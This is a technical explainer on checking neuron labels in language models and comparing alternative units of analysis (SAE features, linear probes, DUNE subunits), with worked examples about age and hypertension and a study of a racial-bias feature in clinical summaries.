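A person checking the label should start with the agent's log of texts and activations, because the agent's written summary may be wrong, as GLM-5.2's was. The log should contain a contrast test for every serious rival reading. If the agent labelled the neuron "elderly patients" without testing a text about a young patient with hypertension, it has not ruled out the risk-factor reading.

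The number of tests also matters. Under SAGE's review instructions, each reading should get at least two or three. Suppose a label is wrong for one in five of the texts it covers. The probability that three randomly chosen texts would all activate the neuron is 0.8³, or 51 percent, so three tests would miss the error about half the time. With 20 texts, the probability falls to about 1 percent.

Once the label is final, someone other than the agent should write new texts to test it. A second person can then mark which texts fit the label without seeing the activations. This also shows whether the label is too vague.

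Texts written from a label cannot reveal concepts the label leaves out, such as football scores, so the checker also needs ordinary texts on which the neuron fires. Running the agent again from a different sample of top texts may find a reading that the first run missed.

Finally, the label should account for the size of the activations. The agent's last reading correctly predicts that the age neuron fires on the original note, but does not explain why its activation is as high as 5.8. The next step is to test notes with and without the patient's two falls.

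## Replacing the neuron with another unit of analysis

More tests can refine the description of a neuron, but the investigator should consider studying another unit if several unrelated concepts remain after sorting the texts. If the age neuron fires on football scores as well as patients' ages, a hospital can't use it to monitor age alone. The investigator should also consider another unit if interventions on the neuron have no effect. If ablating all 40 neurons that fire on the same notes does change the model's answers, that group is the better unit.

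The usual replacements are SAE features, directions found by a linear probe, and subunits made by splitting one neuron. All three can separate patients' ages from football scores. They are less able to separate age from hypertension, because each method derives its units from text, and concepts that always occur together in that text may end up in one unit.

### How an SAE can learn a mixture

An SAE computes feature activations z from a token's vector h, then rebuilds the vector from them:

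z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = D z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and each feature's direction (a column of D) has length 1. Training adjusts both matrices and both constants to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, favours few and small activations. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* also analyses Top-K SAEs, which have no second term and keep only the k largest activations.

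An SAE usually has many more features than h has entries, so it has room for one direction for patients' ages and another for football scores. But neither term of the loss refers to concepts. Suppose the model represents old age by a direction u and hypertension by a perpendicular direction v, both of length 1, and that in the training text every old patient has hypertension and nobody else does. Then h = u + v for every old patient (an invented example, like the others for age in this section). The SAE has two ways to reconstruct this vector exactly:

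- Two features, u and v, each with an activation of 1. The penalty is 2λ.
- One feature in the direction (u + v)/√2, with an activation of √2. The penalty is 1.41λ.

Training favours the single feature, which mixes age with hypertension, but a contrast test can still detect the mixture. For a 35-year-old with hypertension, h = v, and if the encoder reads along the same direction, the activation is 0.71, half its value for an old patient with hypertension. So replacing the neuron with an SAE feature doesn't remove the need for the eight versions of the note.

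### Absorption and splitting

Now suppose that some old patients in the training text don't have hypertension, though all hypertensive patients are still old. The pair of features with the lowest penalty is "old patient", in the direction u, and "old patient with hypertension", in the direction (u + v)/√2. For a hypertensive patient, the second feature alone reconstructs h at a penalty of 1.41λ, so the "old patient" feature stays at zero. The encoder can keep it there by subtracting the hypertension component from the age component.

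Researchers call this feature absorption. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a feature for mathematics that does not activate on algebra because a feature for algebra activates instead. A hospital that monitored the "old patient" feature would miss every old patient with hypertension, which is most of them. The texts that activate the feature most strongly would not reveal the problem, since they would all concern old patients.

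Making the SAE wider can also cause feature splitting. A small SAE might have one feature for stated ages, while a larger one has separate features for children's ages, ages in obituaries and ages of trial participants. Each may be easier to describe than the single broad feature, but the hospital would have to find all of them, and ablating one would leave the others intact.

### Features that stay silent on similar texts

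Tian and colleagues measured how often features miss texts that resemble the ones they fire on. For each feature, they collected 15 short excerpts that activate it and had GPT-4.1 mini write ten new texts like them. Then

sensitivity = new texts that activate the feature / new texts written.

This resembles the precision of a description, but without the description. A badly worded label therefore can't lower the score.

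In a million-feature SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, most features scored well. Of the 1,347 features with the best automatic interpretability scores, 82 (6 percent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. These sensitivity estimates are rough because each used only ten texts. A feature that responds to 70 percent of similar texts has about a 15 percent chance of scoring 0.5 or less, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. It has only a 0.2 percent chance of scoring 0.2 or less, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the 23.

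Bad test texts are also an unlikely explanation. Human judges compared 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature with real excerpts that had activated it. They rated 79 percent of the generated texts indistinguishable from the excerpts and only one unrelated. For further real excerpts, they rated 83 percent indistinguishable.

The 6 percent figure applies to fairly common and simple features. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features and kept 2,061. They dropped features that fired in too few excerpts across two million tokens and those that often failed to fire when an excerpt was cut short. They would probably have dropped a feature that fires on a patient's age only after a long medical history.

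Average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew from 65,000 to a million features, and it also fell with width in seven types of SAE. Absorption would cause such a decline, because a wider SAE has more narrow features that can activate in place of broad ones. However, the filter removed 51 percent of features at the smaller size and 79 percent at the larger, so the averages are not fully comparable.

Low sensitivity can also mean that the feature's concept is narrower than the judges realized. This is likely for features related to age, because such a feature may respond to only some ages.

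### Ages on a curve

A ReLU feature fires when a weighted sum of the entries of h exceeds a threshold, so its boundary is flat. If a model placed ages along a straight line, a single feature could fire on everyone over 65 or everyone under 18, but not only on people between 75 and 90, because one cut divides a line into two parts. On a curve, one cut can isolate a stretch in the middle. Suppose the model represents an age a by the two coordinates a and a². A feature with the activation

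max(0, 165a − a² − 6750)

has the value 56 at 82, and zero at 60 and at 95. Its top texts would all be about very old people, so "old age" would look right, but the feature would be silent on a 95-year-old.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues report that real models represent several graded concepts this way (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, 2026). They ran Llama 3.1 8B on sentences that differed only in an age, a temperature, a day or a colour, and projected the activations at layer 19 onto a few dimensions. The points formed smooth, often curved shapes, which they call manifolds. Their projection is linear, so it cannot create a gap that is absent from the activations, whereas the nonlinear maps on which another Llama model's ages broke at 18 can.

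They then trained five types of SAE on the same layer. Each feature covered part of a curve, and the parts overlapped. None of the SAEs represented a whole curve with a small, fixed group of features. For calendar years, most SAEs learned some features that fired on years with a particular final digit and others that carried information about the decade. If ages worked the same way, "82" would activate one feature for ages ending in 2 and another for the eighties. The first would also fire on "42", but someone who saw only the clinical notes that activated it most might never find out.

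For a graded quantity, then, the better unit may be a group of features. To find such groups, Bhalla and colleagues fit a model of which features fire together:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ g_i s_i),

where s_i is 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't, g_i reflects how often the feature fires overall, and the first sum runs over pairs of features. J_ij is positive if features i and j tend to fire together once the model has accounted for all the others, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Features for the sixties and the eighties would have a negative J, since few sentences state both ages. A J far from zero in either direction suggests that two features belong to the same group.

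The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. But if notes often mention old age and hypertension together, the features for the two would have a positive J. Accounting for the other features removes indirect correlations, but not a direct one that comes from the text itself, so a group can mix two concepts, as a single feature can. Bhalla and colleagues describe this kind of recovery as possible but unreliable.

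Geometry also limits which concepts a combination of features can isolate. Suppose a concept counts as present only when several chosen ReLU features all fire. The region where they all fire is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For a finite set of texts, *A Geometric View* proves that such a combination can isolate a concept exactly when no other text lies inside the smallest convex region containing the concept's texts. If ages lie on a straight line, two features can isolate "75 to 90", but no such combination can isolate "under 5 or over 65", because 35 lies between the two parts. Similarly, if widowed patients are scattered among the other old patients, no amount of feature splitting will separate them. Even where suitable features exist, training may not find them.

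### Features that change between training runs

Curves may also help explain why two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features. One SAE could divide old age at 70, 80 and 90, and the other at 65, 75 and 85. An 82-year-old would share a feature with an 88-year-old in the first SAE and with a 77-year-old in the second. Both SAEs could reconstruct the activations equally well, and neither division would be correct.

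*DUNE* measures the variation in DINOv2, an image model, by training each type of SAE three times from different random starting values, matching the features between runs, and averaging the cosine similarity of the matched pairs. The average was 0.81 for a Top-K SAE, 0.59 for a variant called BatchTopK, and 0.87 for a type designed to be stable. These figures may not carry over to language models, but an investigator who reports a feature for "ages over 80" should at least check whether a second SAE also has one.

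### Directions learned from labels

A linear probe avoids some of these problems because the investigator decides which concept it should find. The investigator labels each text as concerning an old patient or not, and training finds the weights w and constant b for which

P(old) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

fits the labels best. The direction w then replaces the neuron as the unit.

Labels do not help if the training texts never separate the two concepts. Suppose h has one coordinate for old age and one for hypertension, each 1 or 0, and b = −2. If the two always coincide, all three of these probes fit the training notes equally well:

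| Weights for age and hypertension | Old, hypertension | Neither | 35, hypertension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0 and 4 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Only the last column, for a patient absent from the training notes, distinguishes the three probes. Probe training often adds a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which is 16, 8 and 16 for the three rows. This penalty selects the second probe, an even mixture of age and hypertension.

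The problem is easier to fix for a probe than for an SAE, which needs a huge corpus. An investigator can train the probe on the eight versions of the note, in many wordings, and the labels will then favour the first row. Devbunova did the equivalent by training a probe on all four kinds of prompt.

As with a neuron, the investigator still has to intervene to find out whether the model uses the direction. Here, the intervention is to change h along w.

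### Splitting one neuron into subunits

The method in *DUNE* keeps the original neuron but divides its incoming weights. Before any nonlinear function, a neuron's value is the weighted sum w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + b, where q₁, q₂ and so on are the activations of the units that feed into it. Each product is one unit's contribution. The method has four steps:

1. Collect the tokens that activate the neuron most, and list the contributions at each one.
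2. Scale each list to the same length and group similar lists with HDBSCAN.
3. Create one subunit per group. If a unit contributes much more to some groups than to the rest, give its weight to those subunits. Otherwise, divide the weight equally among all of them.
4. Add the subunits' values, which always gives the original neuron's value.

Here is how this could work if the age neuron also fired on football scores:

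| Unit feeding into the neuron | Weight | Value at a patient's age | Value at a score | Weight in age subunit | Weight in football subunit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| medical context | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| sports context | 1.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| numeral | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a patient's age, the age subunit has the value 3 and the football subunit 1, which add up to the original 4. For a football score, the age subunit has the value 1 and the football subunit 4, which add up to the original 5. The sums match exactly, but the split doesn't fully separate age from football, because both subunits share the weight for numerals and so respond a little to any number.

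The method no longer helps if we replace the sports unit with a hypertension unit that is active in every note about an old patient. Every list of contributions then contains both age and hypertension, so the lists form a single group and the method doesn't split the neuron. The method also treats each neuron separately, so it could produce an age subunit from each of the 40 neurons that fire on the same notes.

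The *DUNE* researchers tested the method on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google language model. They split coordinates of a feed-forward layer's output rather than its hidden units. These are some of the results for layer 16:

| Unit | Label predicts firing | Label predicts strength (simulation) | Judge finds the odd text out | Variance preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original neurons | 62.1 | 1.5 | 20.3% | 100% |
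| DUNE subunits | 75.9 | 8.3 | 20.8% | 100% |
| BatchTopK SAE features | 80.7 | 7.0 | 27.8% | 94.3% |

The subunits are easier to label than the neurons and lose nothing in reconstruction, whereas the SAE loses 5.7 percent of the variance. But in the third test, where a language model has to pick out the one unrelated text from a set of five and the other four activate the unit, the subunits score barely above the 20 percent expected from guessing. One reason is that these tests count weak responses as activity, and subunits have many of them. When the researchers counted only activations above 75 percent of a subunit's maximum, the score rose to 38.3 percent, still below the 42.6 percent for BatchTopK. The subunits' lead in simulation disappeared at layer 13 and in a second model, Qwen3 0.6B.

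One of the Gemma neurons split into 24 subunits. The automatic label for the whole neuron was about software development, while the labels for individual subunits included the Middle East, consecutive items and font styles. Splitting a neuron this way is useful when it responds to unrelated topics. In the image model, dividing the weights at random produced much less coherent subunits, so the improvement there does not come merely from having more subunits.

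### A feature for Black patients

The closest published parallel to the age neuron is an SAE feature that Ahsan and Wallace found with a probe in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025). They ran hospital discharge summaries through two sizes of Gemma 2 and recorded each SAE feature's highest activation in each summary. They then trained the probe to predict whether the patient was Black or white from these values. Only 4.3 percent of the summaries mentioned race, so the probe had to rely mostly on other clues.

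In both models, the most predictive feature fired on "Black" and "African-American". By itself, it ranked a random Black patient above a random white one 63 percent of the time in the smaller model and 72 percent in the larger. In the smaller model, it also fired on conditions more common among Black patients, such as preterm labour and gestational hypertension. In both models, it fired on stigmatising topics, including cocaine use, jail and gunshot wounds. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar feature in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

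As with old age and hypertension, at least two accounts fit these activations. The feature may encode the model's estimate that the patient is Black, with cocaine and jail as evidence. Or the SAE may have merged race with topics that often appear beside it in the training text. A note that identifies the patient as white before mentioning cocaine would help distinguish these accounts. The stated race should keep the activation at "cocaine" low if the feature encodes the model's estimate, but the activation should stay high if the SAE merged race with those topics.

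Another of the smaller model's five most predictive features resembles the age neuron even more closely. Its label combines age-related terms with age-related conditions, particularly dementia and Alzheimer's disease. Nobody can tell from the label alone whether the feature would fire on a healthy 82-year-old or on a 50-year-old with early dementia.

Ahsan and Wallace next amplified the Black-patient feature while the models read a summary of a hospital stay and judged whether the patient might become belligerent. The smaller model then described the patient as Black in 100 percent of outputs, and the larger model did so in 78 percent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger, and none of the models' explanations mentioned race. Amplifying a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by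 9 in the larger, though that feature came from a later layer in each model.

The researchers interpret this as an effect of race because they think they changed only race, but the feature also fires on gunshot wounds and fights with the police. Their conclusion is too strong, since amplifying the feature may have directly added violence to the model's representation of the patient. To isolate race, one could state it in the summary and leave the feature alone. Ahsan and Wallace did this for other questions, and for three diagnoses the models favoured "yes" more strongly when the summary described the patient as African-American. The bias is therefore real, but the belligerence experiment doesn't show how much of its effect comes from race.

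Stigmatising wording in a clinical note also moved all nine language models tested in *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) towards recommending less intensive treatment. A contrast test for the Black-patient feature should therefore vary race and wording independently, and one for the age neuron should vary age independently of the phrases doctors use about old patients.

The interpretation of an SAE feature also depends on the corpus. Neuronpedia labels one Gemma feature as being about vehicle maintenance and repairs, but Ahsan and Wallace found that it fired on replacements of heart valves and tubes in the hospital summaries. A hospital that searched the existing labels for medical terms would have missed this feature.

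Ablating the Black-patient feature had a clear effect on a simple task. When the models invented patients with a given condition, the share who were Black fell:

| Condition | No intervention | Prompt warning against stereotypes | Feature ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ablation did very little on real summaries and written pain cases. Ahsan and Wallace removed all the race-related features they had found, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger, and the models' preference between "yes" and "no" changed by at most 2.9 percent. The gap between Black and white patients stayed the same in three of five comparisons and shrank slightly in two, while asking the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four. Ablating features in five layers at once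 did no better than ablating them in one.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in longer clinical texts the models spread information about race across many features and mix it with medical concepts. If so, the remaining bias may pass through features with labels such as "hypertension", and ablating those would also remove information the model needs for diagnosis.
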